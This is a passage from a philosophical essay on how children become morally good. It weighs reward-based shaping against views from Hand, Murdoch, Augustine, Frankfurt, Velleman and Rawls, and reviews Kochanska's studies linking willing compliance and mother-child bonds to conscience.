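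The rest of the problem concerns motivation. Children learn morality from people they trust and want to stay close to. Without those ties they would hardly learn it, but the same ties may later stop them from judging what they were taught. Curren presents this worry as a dilemma he calls the paradox of progressive morality. If a girl's upbringing limits her ability to criticise its morality, she can never be confident that the morality is sound. If her upbringing doesn't limit that ability, critical thinking may weaken the feelings that lead her to put morality first. She might then become a free-rider who benefits from other people's honesty and cheats when it suits her.

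Curren's tentative solution is to make giving and asking for reasons one of the habits children acquire. A girl brought up this way would come to think of herself as both fair and truthful. Cheating would conflict with her idea of herself as fair, and refusing to question a bad rule would conflict with her idea of herself as truthful.

Curren finds support in self-determination theory, which Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed from research on motivation. It holds that everyone needs to feel competent, connected to others and in charge of their own actions. People more readily adopt a standard as their own when someone gives them a reason that makes sense to them, acknowledges what they would rather do, and puts little pressure on them. Curren concludes that adults should never threaten to reject a child for noticing their faults. He quotes what Aristotle said before criticising a theory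 his friends had introduced: "piety requires us to honor truth above our friends".

This is sensible advice, but the evidence for it is indirect. A child who accepts a good reason for tidying up has adopted her teacher's standard, which is different from being able to criticise it. Julia Annas, whose work Curren discusses, suggests why so few people go beyond the morality they grew up with. They would have to pull away from groups that comfort and support them, so they excuse or overlook those groups' failings. Yet moral reformers do go beyond it, and they too were once children whose parents imposed habits on them. Imposed habits evidently do not rule out independent judgement, though nobody in this debate has measured what makes it more likely.

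### Whose virtues?

Lawrence Kohlberg, a psychologist who studied how children's moral reasoning develops, rejected the idea that people become good by being trained in virtues. He called this the "bag of virtues" approach, because each educator fills the bag with his own favourites. He observed that what one person calls integrity, another calls stubbornness. He also cited studies from the 1920s in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren chances to cheat. Cheating in one situation did not reliably predict cheating in another, so it seemed misleading to call some children honest and others dishonest. Kohlberg wanted teachers to discuss moral dilemmas with their pupils instead, so that the pupils could reason their way to a better understanding of justice.

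The charge of arbitrariness also applies to the reward account, since praise can strengthen whatever trait an adult likes. But Kohlberg's remedy is little help with a four-year-old who is hitting someone. After working in schools he changed his mind, and in 1978 he wrote that moral education had to be partly "indoctrinative", because real children steal, cheat and fight. If he was right, adults have to train children in some standards before the children can assess them, and the adults need a principle for choosing those standards.

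### Hand's division of labour

Michael Hand offers such a principle and the clearest philosophical defence of a limited place for reward. In *Moral education and indoctrination*, Hand (2018) defines what it is to subscribe to a standard. A girl subscribes to "take turns" if she intends to take turns, habitually does so, and feels good when she does and bad when she does not. Her subscription is moral if she also wants and expects everyone else to do the same, and supports some penalty for those who refuse.

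Moral formation produces this combination. Hand (2019), in *Moral education and the justification of basic moral standards*, lists five main methods: telling children what to do, rewarding them when they comply, punishing them when they do not, following the standards oneself, and letting them see one's reactions to other people's conduct. All five occur in an ordinary morning at nursery. The teacher says "take turns", smiles when the girl obeys, takes the truck away when the girl grabs it, waits for her own turn at the sink, and thanks another child for waiting.

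Teachers and pupils then use moral inquiry to examine whether a standard deserves this support. Hand, in *Moral education in the community of inquiry*, says that teachers should argue for keeping promises and against a ban on homosexual acts, because the reasons are decisive in each case. He thinks the arguments about whether it is wrong to eat meat are inconclusive, so teachers should present both sides and leave pupils to decide.

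His own argument for the basic standards starts from three facts about human life. People are roughly equal, in that nobody is strong enough to ignore the anger of everyone else. They care about others, but unevenly and unreliably. And there are not enough goods to satisfy everyone. Groups of such people tend to fall into conflict. To prevent it, they need standards against killing, stealing and lying, and in favour of fairness, keeping promises and helping those in need.

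The philosopher John White imagined a pupil who accepts all this but sees no reason not to steal sweets after school, since one theft will not cause society to collapse. Hand replies that her subscription to the standard, including her habit of resisting temptation and her dislike of feeling guilty, should stop her in the shop. The argument is meant instead for calmer moments, when she wonders whether to keep the standard at all. She might then consider only pretending to keep it, but Hand points out that she would find it hard to deceive her family and friends for years, and that most people care at least somewhat about those they would harm.

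In this theory, reward helps build dispositions that work when there is no time to argue, and reasons give the child grounds for keeping them. This modest role still depends on rewards having the effect Hand expects, and the experiments with cubes and balloons make that doubtful for promised gifts. His list is therefore more plausible if "rewarding" mostly means praising.

Doret de Ruyter, another philosopher of education, objected that Hand should have used more empirical research. Her example was smacking, because Hand treats whether it is wrong as an open question. She cited a 2002 meta-analysis by Elizabeth Gershoff, which she read as showing that smacking brings immediate obedience but does not lead children to internalise the rule. Hand replied in *In defence of rational moral education* (2019) that philosophers may rely on common sense for very general claims, and that the results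 on internalisation were mixed. He gave particular weight to research by Robert Larzelere and colleagues, based on parents' daily diaries. In those families, reasoning backed up by punishment was highly effective at preventing further misbehaviour. This does not show whether smacking adds anything that a milder punishment would not. In a 2016 meta-analysis by Gershoff and Andrew Grogan-Kaylor, smacking was associated with worse outcomes on most measures, though such correlations cannot prove that it caused them.

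### What counts as indoctrination

Hand's theory is meant to solve a problem about honesty in teaching. Moral educators want children to believe that moral standards are justified, but reasonable people disagree about morality, and it seems wrong to teach a disputed view as settled.

Hand defines indoctrination as causing people to hold beliefs on some basis other than relevant evidence and argument. Suppose a teacher wants her class to believe that eating meat is wrong. If the arguments are inconclusive, they will not reliably persuade everyone, so she has to add charm, pressure or praise for those who agree. Because evidence did not produce the resulting beliefs, new evidence does little to correct them. White thinks the wrong lies instead in the teacher's intention to stop pupils from reflecting. A teacher who welcomes questions but wins everyone over by being adored would be indoctrinating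 them on Hand's definition but not on White's.

Hand's definition of indoctrination does not cover rewarding a girl for sharing, because the reward is meant to change her intentions, feelings and habits rather than her beliefs. His critic Ben Kotzee thought this missed the greater danger that adults may reward and punish children for the wrong things. In *Defining morality, applying standards and shaping attitudes*, Hand (2020) replied that he applies a similar test to attitudes, under which adults should train children only in standards that have a sound justification and should explain that justification as soon as the children can understand it.

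But it is difficult to train a child's feelings without affecting her beliefs. A four-year-old whose teacher praises her for sharing will probably come to believe that sharing is good, years before she can follow an argument for it based on scarcity and conflict. Ferkany (2018), in *Review of A Theory of Moral Education*, draws on the Aristotelian view that people whose desires have gone badly wrong cannot feel the force of good reasons. If that is right, the rewards a child receives at four help determine which arguments will convince her as a teenager. Ferkany suggests that some indoctrination may be unavoidable, and that the interesting question is which kinds abuse a teacher's power.

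Good arguments do not remove the danger either. Sowey and Lockrobin, in *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry*, point out that a pupil may accept a sound argument because of the teacher's status or to please the teacher. By Hand's own definition, the pupil would then hold a justified belief on the wrong basis. They also doubt that busy teachers can reliably tell settled moral questions from disputed ones. In a reply, *Directing moral inquiry* (2020), Hand denies that this asks too much of teachers. Even if he is right, his definition limits what teachers can safely praise. They can praise pupils for listening or for giving a reason, but praising them for reaching the correct moral conclusion gives them a motive for believing it that has nothing to do with whether it is true.

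Moral education as White describes it could shorten the period in which children are guided by approval but have no reasons. In his example, three-year-old Jason pushes over his little sister Alice, and their mother tells him that he has hurt her and should give her a cuddle. The mother's reason is Alice's pain, which Jason can see for himself. Hoffman called this induction. Hand complained that White had not spelled out his argument, and that if concern for others were strong and reliable enough, people would not need moral standards.

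Prendergast (2025), in *On Justification in Moral Education*, defends White by comparing morality with other school subjects. Teachers can give children good reasons in arithmetic without explaining what numbers ultimately are, and likewise Jason's mother does not have to prove that pain matters. Prendergast would let teachers use several kinds of justification together. The comparison works well when Jason asks why he shouldn't push Alice, as he is likely to, but less well when a teenager asks why people should punish those who feel no concern for others. Hand's argument about conflict gives her a fuller answer.

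### Compassion and the street full of windows

D'Olimpio accepts much of Hand's theory but thinks it leaves out the virtues, especially compassion. In her view, emotions come first because they move people to act on moral standards and to be reasonable about them. She wants schools to extend children's sympathy beyond their families and friends, particularly to people society has treated as less than equal. She also follows Martha Nussbaum in thinking that moral knowledge includes perceiving a situation vividly and with feeling, as well as knowing that certain statements are true.

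Hand replied that she had overlooked moral formation, which is supposed to supply the motivation. He agrees that schools should cultivate courage and patience, but he does not call them moral, because nobody thinks people should be punished for lacking them. His appeal to moral formation answers the point about motivation if his five methods work, but it does not answer the point about perception. A girl may intend to be fair, and feel guilty whenever she is not, yet fail to notice a quiet boy who has been waiting all morning.

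Aldridge (2019), in *The Moral Contract, Sympathy and Becoming Human*, illustrates the point about perception with his own comfortable street. When he looks at his neighbours' windows, he does not see ways in, and stealing never occurs to him. A burglar with a different upbringing sees poor locks, good cover and things to sell. Aldridge doubts that an argument about social conflict would change the burglar's mind, and he does not think his own honesty depends on one. Stealing does not occur to him, just as grabbing does not occur to the girl, but he means something richer than a missing option. He thinks education should be about "becoming human" and not centrally about transmitting knowledge. Older people offer the young a world in which some things matter, and the young respond in their own way.

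Aldridge also argues that Hand's theory relies on sympathy where reasoning is no longer enough. In Aldridge's experience, 14-year-olds often ask why they should not free-ride, and Hand's answer is partly that human beings are not so unsympathetic. If the theory depends so much on sympathy, Aldridge says, schools should give priority to cultivating it.

Hand described the contrast between becoming human and transmitting knowledge as rhetorical mischief, because he gives moral formation a large role and is glad for schools to increase sympathy. He also correctly pointed out that limited sympathy was always a premise of his argument. But he treats it as a permanent human trait, while Aldridge suspects that upbringing produces much of it. If so, some of the most important moral formation takes place before Hand's argument can begin, and Aldridge does not think that rewards, punishments and good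 examples are enough to explain that formation.

### Does moral argument change anyone's behaviour?

Hand says that a fundamental reason for moral inquiry is to reinforce moral formation. Sowey and Lockrobin doubt that inquiry does this reliably. They cite reviews suggesting that moral reasoning has little influence on how kindly children behave, compared with warm parenting, sparing use of power in discipline, good relationships with teachers and friends, and reinforcement of good behaviour. They also cite Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who found that professional ethicists behave no better than other people of similar social background.

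The finding about ethicists is less damaging than it sounds. The people in the comparison group also grew up hearing reasons for being honest and kind, so the research tests the effect of a great deal of extra moral philosophy, not the effect of giving a child no reasons at all. The evidence about children is more relevant. It suggests that a school should not expect a weekly ethics debate to make pupils much kinder by next term. It also supports the use of feedback, since reinforcement seems to help, though so do warmth and friendship.

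Hand could accept all this and still defend inquiry. He gives the example of a child brought up to be appalled by premarital sex and homosexuality, whose moral reactions may be fully consistent with one another. More approval from her parents would only strengthen these reactions, and she needs arguments to discover that they have no good basis. Inquiry may rarely make people behave better by the standards they already hold, but they can use it to learn which of those standards to give up.

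### Where feedback has to stop

These philosophers generally allow that feedback can start good conduct, show a child what others expect, and help turn single acts into habits. The limit they most widely accept is that a child cannot learn from feedback whether a standard is right.

Suppose the girl, now seven, says that taking turns at nursery was unfair because the loudest children always got the most turns. A frown might stop her from saying so, and a smile might encourage her to repeat it, but neither bears on whether she is right. To answer her, an adult has to discuss who got turns and why, and perhaps admit that the teacher was wrong. Aldridge and D'Olimpio would place the limit of reward-based shaping earlier, because the girl had to notice the quiet children who were not getting turns before she could ask whether the turns were fair.

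## Love as attention to what is good

On love-centred accounts, what a girl loves largely determines whether she notices the quiet children. If she loves only the truck, rewarding her for better conduct may not stop her from seeing the boy as an obstacle to getting it. Some of these accounts therefore hold that a person becomes good by coming to love the right things in the way they deserve.

### Loving things in the right order

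In *City of God*, written early in the fifth century, Augustine defined virtue as "the order of love". He was discussing a passage in Genesis in which the sons of God marry the daughters of men for their beauty. He thought beauty was a good that God made, and that the sons of God went wrong by loving it more than God, who is a greater good. In the same way, when a miser prefers his gold to justice, the fault lies with the miser and not the gold.

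In *De doctrina christiana*, Augustine says a person can get the order of her loves wrong by loving what she ought not to love, failing to love what she ought to, or loving something more or less than it deserves. In *Of the Morals of the Catholic Church*, he describes the traditional virtues as forms of love for God. Courage, for instance, is love that leads a person to bear anything readily for the sake of what she loves. On this view, a girl who grabs a truck from a boy does so because she loves it more than she loves him, and she can be good without having to stop liking trucks.

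A reward learner also ranks things, but only by what each action brings her. She can be wrong about how much pleasure the truck will give her, but if she is right, nothing in the update rule counts that pleasure as excessive. Augustine thinks it can be excessive, because the boy deserves more love than the truck, whatever she gets from either. That judgement needs a standard outside the learner, which for Augustine was God. The novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch (1919–1999) wanted to keep such a standard without believing in God.

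### The work of looking

Murdoch took her central idea, attention, from Simone Weil (1909–1943), a French philosopher and political activist who became a kind of Christian mystic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Iris Murdoch*, Weil thought of attention as emptying oneself and waiting for a truth to appear. Its ultimate object was God, but people and school subjects deserved it too. In an essay on school studies, Weil claimed that an hour spent on a geometry problem is not wasted even if the pupil fails to solve it, because the effort trains the attention needed for prayer and for people who are suffering.

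Murdoch left out God and made attention more active. She defined it as "a just and loving gaze directed upon an individual reality". She thought it was difficult because people see one another through fantasy, resentment and self-preoccupation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three points at which attention can fail. A teacher may not notice that a quiet boy is unhappy. She may notice but be unable to keep her mind off her own bad morning. Or she may think about him at length and still see only the sulky child she took him for in September. If the head teacher criticised her for neglecting him, she might watch him more closely and still see him as sulky.

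In *The Sovereignty of Good*, Murdoch argued against a picture of morality that she found in the British philosophy of her time. She compared it to a visit to a shop, where a customer inspects goods that anyone else could see equally well and then freely chooses among them. The customer's thoughts matter only as preparation for the choice. Murdoch called this picture partly behaviourist because it tied the meaning of an action to what other people could observe. She objected that people do not all see the same goods. "I can only choose within the world I can see", she wrote, and she thought that people build that world through what they attend to between choices.

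### The mother-in-law

Murdoch's most famous example is about a mother, M, who thinks her son has married beneath him. Her daughter-in-law, D, is good-hearted but strikes M as unpolished, sometimes rude and "tiresomely juvenile". M never lets this opinion show and behaves beautifully towards D. To keep M's conduct out of the story, Murdoch suggests that D may have moved away or died. M then admits to herself that she is conventional, possibly snobbish and certainly jealous, and decides, "Let me look again". Gradually she comes to see D as simple and spontaneous rather than vulgar and undignified. Jamieson (2020), in *The Case of M and D in Context*, points out that M learns this without getting any new information about D. Murdoch accepts that someone in M's position might be deceiving herself, but she stipulates that M now sees D as she really is.

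The case supports an argument against the reward account:

1. M has become morally better in at least one respect.
2. Her conduct has not changed.
3. Shaping works by changing conduct.
4. So some moral formation is not the shaping of conduct.

The first premise is plausible even though M treated D the same way throughout, because most people would mind discovering that a relative had politely despised them for years. M has also come to see D more kindly as well as more accurately, and accuracy alone does not guarantee kindness. Julius King, a character in Murdoch's novel *A Fairly Honourable Defeat*, sees other people's vanity very clearly and uses it to hurt them.

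The philosopher Stanley Cavell thought the change was too small to reveal much about moral learning. In his view, M overcomes her snobbery about one woman but does not come to see herself or her world differently. Jamieson replies that M's concepts also change. To see that D is spontaneous, M has to learn how spontaneity differs from a lack of dignity, and she can then apply the distinction to other people. This makes M's progress more important, but it also helps the defender of reward, because if M judges other people differently, she will probably treat some of them differently.

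The story doesn't rule this out, because Murdoch stipulates only what M does and leaves open what she would do in other circumstances. If D had come back with no money, M might once have sent a cheque, whereas now she would offer D a room. Murdoch would probably expect such differences, since she thought people reveal their moral character in their choice of words, their silences and what they find funny. The case therefore does not refute the identity claim, which is about dispositions. It is a bigger problem for the mechanism claim, because nobody can have rewarded M for new dispositions she has not yet shown.

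A defender can look for the rewards in M's childhood instead. Murdoch describes M as well-intentioned and capable of self-criticism, so M's change of mind may have come from a virtue she already had. Perhaps M's mother praised her whenever she admitted to being unfair, until looking again became a habit. Looking is something a person does, so praise could strengthen it as it strengthens sharing. This is the best reply to the argument, and Murdoch can accept much of it, since she thought acting well depends largely on what people habitually attend to.

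But the habit of looking again does not determine what M will see. A girl whose father praises her for checking her sums still has to work out the answers from the numbers. If M's mother had praised her for charitable opinions rather than for looking again, M might have grown up to think well of everybody, including people who cheated her. The simulator's feedback could train the baseball players to read a pitch because the right answer was already known, but nobody knew the right answer about D.

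Another person could still have helped M to see D better, and Jamieson suggests that M might talk to someone who knows D. Jamieson also discusses the drawing that looks like either a duck or a rabbit. You can help someone who sees only the rabbit by telling her that its ears can also be seen as a bill. Similarly, a friend might tell M that D chatters when she is nervous, which would show M how to look without rewarding her for looking.

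Approval may explain M's snobbery better than it explains how she overcame it. If her friends laughed at people with the wrong accent, she learned from their laughter what to notice in D. Martha Nussbaum complained that Murdoch showed almost no interest in such social influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that people absorb stereotypes of race, class and gender passively, often without knowing it, whereas Murdoch mostly wrote as though people formed their outlook by their own efforts of attention.

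A defender of reward could also say M rewards herself. She may be proud of her fair-mindedness, perhaps because she imagines the approval of someone she admires, as in Byrnes's theory. That would explain why she takes the trouble to look. But her pride would depend on believing she had been fair, and she could get the same pride with less effort by deciding D was charming and leaving it there. Murdoch thought such comforting stories were a major obstacle to seeing other people. To avoid this problem, the defender has to say the reward depends on M seeing D correctly. M may well find it satisfying to get someone right, but then her reward does not come from anyone's approval.

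### Why another boy will not do

M's case is about how a person sees someone. A second argument against the reward account is about whether anyone else could take that person's place. Suppose the boy moves away in the summer and a new boy arrives who is just as much fun. Playing with either of them is worth 0.8 to the girl. If she is a reward learner who values the boys only for the fun, she loses nothing in the exchange. If she loved the first boy, she will miss him even while she enjoys herself as much as before. The argument runs as follows:

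1. A reward learner treats sources of equal reward as interchangeable.
2. Someone who loves a person does not treat that person as interchangeable with anyone else.
3. So loving a person is different from valuing him as a source of reward.

If becoming good is largely learning to love, as Augustine and Murdoch thought, this is a serious gap in the reward account.

In *The Reasons of Love*, Frankfurt (2009) describes love as a disinterested concern for the good of a particular person or thing. He contrasts it with charity, since someone who wants to help the sick can help any sick person, but a lover will accept no substitute for the person he loves. Frankfurt also denies that love has to be a response to someone's merits. He loved his children before they were born, when he knew nothing about them, and he suspects that he would still love them even if they turned out "ferociously wicked".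 In his view, they are precious to him because he loves them, not the other way round.

A reward theorist may agree with parts of this. Frankfurt (2005), in *Getting It Right*, holds that a lover takes the beloved's interests as his own, so he benefits when the beloved flourishes. McKeever (2019), in *What Can We Learn About Romantic Love from Harry Frankfurt’s Account*, points out that this seems to conflict with the idea that love is disinterested, because it gives the lover more ways to benefit. Frankfurt answers that the lover gets the benefits of loving only if he cares about the beloved selflessly. A reward theorist could accept that answer and say that the boy's happiness has become one of the girl's rewards.

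Murdoch's view is harder to translate in this way, because she thinks that to love is to recognise that someone else is separate from oneself. Whiting (2025) uses this contrast to criticise Frankfurt, who treated Agamemnon's sacrifice of his daughter Iphigenia as a kind of self-sacrifice. Even if Agamemnon lost part of himself, Iphigenia was the one who died. Frankfurt's theory also fits awkwardly with an account of moral formation. He thinks that people can love something utterly bad, and that nothing is worthy or unworthy of love independently of what people are like and care about. If he is right, M could not have discovered that D had deserved her love all along.

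In *Love as a Moral Emotion*, Velleman (1999) stays closer to Murdoch. He thinks love is a response to a value that every person has. When we love someone, we drop the emotional defences that usually keep other people from affecting us, and really look at them. Velleman explains this value with Kant's distinction between price and dignity: an equivalent can replace something that has a price, but nothing can replace something that has dignity.

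Velleman uses the distinction to solve a puzzle from childhood. Adults tell a girl that she is special and then that everyone is, so she wonders what is so special about that. Velleman answers that calling her special means that people should appreciate her for herself, without comparing her with anyone. Two children can therefore be equally valuable although neither could replace the other. A reward learner has to compare options, because she cannot do everything and needs a common scale for choosing. A number on that scale works like a price, since anything else with the same number is just as good.

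The argument fails as it stands because a defender of reward can reject the first premise. Values can attach to particular people. The girl may find it rewarding when this boy is happy and feel nothing when an exact copy of him is happy. She would then refuse to exchange him for the copy, and the mathematics of reward learning allows such a preference.

But the reply does not explain how the value came to attach to the boy himself and not just to his qualities. Learners usually generalise. If a learner has enjoyed playing with a boy who tells jokes, she will expect to enjoy playing with the next boy who tells jokes. She will also expect less enjoyment from playing with the first boy if he falls ill and stops being fun. If she loves him, though, she goes on valuing him through such changes. Writing his name into her reward function, like writing in fairness, describes this without explaining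 it.

The reply also implies that other goods could replace the boy. If his company is worth 0.8 to the girl and two trucks are worth 0.5 each, she should take the trucks. Giving him a much larger number would prevent that exchange, but goods with a larger total could still replace him. Velleman makes a related point that people who call a child irreplaceable because nobody else is quite like her are treating her as the only applicant who fits a very specific job description. She has no replacement in practice but could still have one in principle.

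The defender can fairly answer that love does not end trade-offs. A mother who loves her son may still miss his bedtime to finish some work, and numbers can represent the choices of anyone who chooses consistently. But people also show by grieving that someone is irreplaceable. Parents who lose a child and later have another may become as happy as before, but few would say that the second child had made up for the loss of the first. In the simple model, a learner has nothing left to grieve for once it stops expecting the lost reward and gets as much reward from elsewhere.

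Philosophers of love disagree about how to explain irreplaceability, so the difficulty is not unique to the reward theorist. *Irreplaceability and the Desire Account of Love* criticises three prominent explanations and proposes one based on desire, which a reward theorist might be able to adapt.

### Practices that train love

Frankfurt thinks that nobody can start or stop loving just by deciding to, which makes it hard to see how anyone could set out to love better. Gomes (2026), in *Iris Murdoch on God and Good*, notes that Murdoch wanted philosophers to ask whether and how people can make themselves morally better. Her answer was that although people cannot decide to love, they can practise attending to something outside themselves. She gave the example of learning Russian. The grammar does not depend on what the student wants, and she makes progress only by respecting it. A teacher can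 mark her work without encouraging her to deceive herself, because the teacher knows the language.

The Christian philosopher James K. A. Smith puts more weight on the body and on routine. In *Desiring the Kingdom* (2009), he argues that people are shaped less by what they believe than by what they love, and that repeated practices train their love, often without their noticing. He calls such practices liturgies, and includes visits to the mall as well as church services. A teenager who spends every Saturday at the mall may come to want the life she sees in the window displays, although nobody there has argued for it.

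Smith takes from Augustine the idea that people are what they love, and his account of how they come to love things is close to Aristotle's habituation. A nursery teacher could apply it at snack time by having the children pour juice for one another before they pour their own. After a few months, another child's empty cup might bother one of them. This need not be shaping, because the teacher may follow the same routine every day without rewarding or correcting anyone. But the routine may be pleasant, and a defender of reward could suggest that the pleasure trains the children.

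Repeated practice does not reliably produce the intended love. Many people go to church all their lives and remain unkind. In *Awaiting the King* (2017), Smith calls this the "Godfather" problem, after the film in which Michael Corleone renounces Satan at a baptism while his men murder his rivals. One explanation is that the practices of Corleone's family influenced him more than the Church's did. That may be true, but the theory needs a way to predict which practices will have more influence. Murdoch's account suggests that this depends partly on attention, since a child can pour juice every day for a year without looking at whose cup it is.

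### When love is unfair

A girl who has come to love the boy has a new motive to be unfair. She may save the truck for him while a quieter child keeps waiting.

Frankfurt accepts that love is partial. He discusses Bernard Williams's example of a man who can save only one of several people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams said that if the man stops to reflect that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has "one thought too many". Frankfurt adds that the marriage alone is not enough, because the man might hate his wife, and she might have tried to murder him. If he loves her, her need already gives him a stronger reason to save her than to save a stranger. Most people would agree that he should save her. But they would object if a nursery teacher gave her own son extra turns with a toy truck because she loved him, so love cannot be the only thing that matters.

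Velleman denies that love itself is partial. He thinks the man should save his wife because of the commitments and history they share, not because love has made her worth more than the others. In his experience, sympathy for his own children extends naturally to their classmates, and he finds it bizarre that anyone could show love for their own children by having less compassion for other people's. Foster (2016) objects in *The Priority of the Good Over Right in Love* that Velleman ignores the historical dimension of love, and many couples would say their shared history is part of their love. Velleman also protects love from criticism partly by definition. If a father is ruthless towards other children for the sake of his own, Velleman says his motive could hardly be love. But the father would call it love, and a theory of moral formation has to explain how devotion like his could become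 fairer.

Murdoch answers that really looking at people is itself an exercise of justice. If the girl looks properly at the boy, she will see that he has had the truck all morning, and if she looks at the quieter child, she will see how long that child has been waiting. This is a good answer to favouritism among people she pays attention to, but it helps less with people she never looks at. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Murdoch seldom wrote about strangers in distant places who need help.

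Augustine thought that we should love everyone equally but, because nobody can help everyone, give special care to those whom time, place and circumstance have brought close to us, as if by lot. A teacher can therefore look after her own class before the children across town without supposing that the others matter less. Her affection within the class will still be uneven, so she may need a rule about turns and perhaps a kitchen timer. The timer gives a turn even to a child whom nobody has noticed, but nobody will think of using one until someone notices that such children are missing out.

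## Being loved and being approved of

Using a kitchen timer to share the truck doesn't make a girl care whether the turns are fair. Augustine and Murdoch explained such care by what a person loves. Other writers think a child becomes good by first being loved.

This love differs from approval because it does not depend on conduct. A father can be cross with his daughter for grabbing, and tell her so, without loving her any less. His approval has to vary with what she does, or she could learn nothing from it.

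Love of this kind gives a simple reward learner no guidance. Suppose a hug is worth 0.5 to the girl. If her father hugs her every evening whatever she has done, the hug adds the same amount to a day of grabbing as to a day of sharing, so it gives her no reason to prefer either. If he hugs her only when she has shared, sharing gains 0.5 over grabbing. The update rule therefore implies that a parent who wants a good child should make affection conditional.

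### Answering love with love

John Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, a book that first appeared in 1971, took the opposite view. He proposed three psychological laws to explain how people acquire a sense of justice:

1. If a family is just, and the parents love their child and show it by caring for the child's good, the child comes to love them.
2. If a person has formed such attachments, and belongs to a group whose arrangements are fair and known to be fair, she comes to like and trust the other members as they visibly do their part.
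3. If she has formed both kinds of attachment, and her society's institutions are just and known to be just, she acquires a sense of justice as she sees that she and the people she cares about benefit from them.

In each case, people respond in kind to how others behave. At nursery, for instance, the girl comes to trust the other children as she sees them wait their turn when they could have grabbed.

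The first law matters most here because the other two build on it. *Rawls on Moral Psychology I* (2012) quotes a stronger wording, that "the child comes to love the parents only if they manifestly first love him". Rawls thought that when a child recognises that her parents care about her for her own sake, she acquires a new desire, for their good. This love is not a way of getting things from them, since a child who acted lovingly just to get food and comfort would have the same desires as before. Rawls contrasted a tradition in which training supplies motives that children lack, largely through approval and disapproval, with one in which moral feeling grows out of capacities they already have. The reward account belongs to the first tradition, and the first law comes from the second.

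Rawls used the law to distinguish guilt from fear. Suppose the girl has broken her mother's favourite cup. If she is only afraid of punishment, she will want to hide the pieces and will be relieved if her mother blames the cat. If she loves and trusts her mother, she will tend to see the breakage as her mother sees it, and will want to own up and make peace. Rawls thought a child without these inclinations would not be feeling guilt. He also distinguished guilt from the fear of losing a parent's affection, which can also make a child want to hide the pieces. *John Rawls and Liberal Guilt* contrasts this view with the Freudian one, in which guilt comes from anxiety about authority.

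Eysenck's theory of conscience does not allow for this distinction, because the conditioned anxiety he described is a kind of fear. But Rawls was relying on the psychology of his day and on plausibility, and his "only if" looks too strong, because many children love parents who neglect them. Love also doesn't guarantee that the parents' rules are good. Rawls accepted that a small child doesn't know what would justify a rule, so she takes her parents' standards on trust. That is why his first law requires a just family, and why he needed the other two.

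The American philosopher of education Nel Noddings made being cared for even more central. In *Caring* (1984), she describes a carer as someone who attends closely to another person and becomes ready to act for that person's purposes. The relation is complete only when the other person receives the care, as a baby does by smiling or settling. Most of the time, people care for those close to them without any sense of duty. When they don't feel like caring, Noddings thinks they can draw on the wish to remain someone who cares and on memories of caring and being cared for, so a child with few such memories has less to draw on.

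Noddings recommends a practice she calls confirmation, which is close to praise. When a child does something wrong, the adult looks for the best motive consistent with the facts and tells the child she sees it. If the girl grabbed the truck to cheer up a crying friend, her teacher might say, "You wanted to help him, but it was still the other boy's turn." The teacher has to know the girl well to say this truthfully. A reward theorist could fairly call it feedback, since it responds to something the girl did. But unlike a frown, it tells her what was good in her as well as what was wrong with the act.

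### Willing and half-hearted obedience

Rawls's first law implies that children who feel loved should adopt their parents' rules more willingly. Grazyna Kochanska has spent decades observing how willingly children obey and what they do when they are alone.

Kochanska, Coy and Murray (2001), in *The Development of Self-Regulation in the First Four Years of Life*, followed 108 children in Iowa, observing them at about 14, 22, 33 and 45 months. In one task, a mother asked her child to tidy away many toys. In the other, she told the child not to touch some very attractive toys on a low shelf. The researchers coded the child's behaviour in 30-second segments.

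They distinguished two ways of obeying. A child showed committed compliance if she tidied eagerly, going from one pile of toys to the next, or if she looked at the shelf, said "no touch" and turned away. She showed situational compliance if she tidied half-heartedly and only while her mother kept her at it, or if she left the shelf when told to but soon hovered near it again.

| Share of segments with each kind of compliance | At 14 months | At 45 months |
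|---|---|---|
| Tidying up, committed | 14% | 29% |
| Tidying up, situational | 14% | 32% |
| Leaving the toys alone, committed | 40% | 85% |
| Leaving the toys alone, situational | 9% | 4% |

To measure internalisation, the researchers watched what the children did without their mothers. At 33 and 45 months, the mother asked the child to finish tidying and went into the next room for five minutes. At every age, each child also spent eight minutes near the forbidden toys without the mother, with a dull sorting task to do. After the first minute, a woman the child didn't know came in, played with three of the toys and left.

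Children who had obeyed willingly tended to keep to the rules when alone. Of 24 correlations between committed compliance and conduct alone, 12 were statistically significant, the largest about 0.4. For situational compliance, none of the positive correlations was significant, but two negative ones were. The results held when the researchers controlled for how forcefully each mother used her power. *A Longitudinal Study of the Roots of Preschoolers' Conscience* (Kochanska, Aksan and Koenig, 1995), an earlier study of 99 children, also found that committed compliance in toddlers predicted internalisation at preschool age, and that situational compliance did not.

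A mother who praised her child for each toy put in the basket would reward obedience whether or not it was willing, but only willing obedience was associated with good behaviour in private.

The finding is less striking, however, because the two measures are very similar. A child who is eagerly tidying with her mother may simply carry on when her mother leaves, and Kochanska and her co-authors suggest that committed compliance may already be an early form of internalisation. The link was also specific to the task, since children who tidied willingly were more likely to keep tidying on their own, but mostly no more likely to stay away from the forbidden toys. At this age, children seem to adopt particular rules rather than a general wish to be good.

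Children with more fearful temperaments were more willing to leave the forbidden toys alone, but no more willing to tidy up. Fear may therefore help a child hold back without helping her carry out a task.

### A bond that runs in both directions

Kochanska's explanation of willing obedience is close to Rawls's. Some mothers and children have what she calls a mutually responsive orientation, in which each responds readily to the other and they enjoy being together. According to the review *Assessing the parent–infant relationship*, observers assess this by watching a parent and baby have a snack, play, take a bath or open a present. They rate the pair's shared routines, communication, cooperation and emotional tone, little of which involves praise or correction.

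Kochanska and Murray (2000), in *Mother-Child Mutually Responsive Orientation and Conscience Development*, measured how responsive mothers and children were to each other in the toddler and preschool years, then tested the conscience of 83 of the children at early school age. They observed how the children behaved alone and with other children, and assessed how they thought about moral questions. A more responsive bond predicted a stronger conscience, even after the researchers controlled for how strong the child's conscience had been earlier. The bond in the toddler years had its own effect, whether or not it was still as good at preschool age.

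Kochanska, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Pathways to conscience*, then looked for the steps between the mother-child bond and conscience. They observed the bond at 9, 14 and 22 months, possible intermediate steps at 33 months, guilt at 45 months, and moral conduct and thinking at 56 months. Children with a better bond enjoyed their mothers' company more and obeyed more willingly, and both of these linked the bond to moral conduct. Only enjoyment linked it to moral thinking. The bond predicted guilt directly, not through any of the steps the researchers had measured. The mothers' use of power did not explain any of the results once the other steps were in the analysis.

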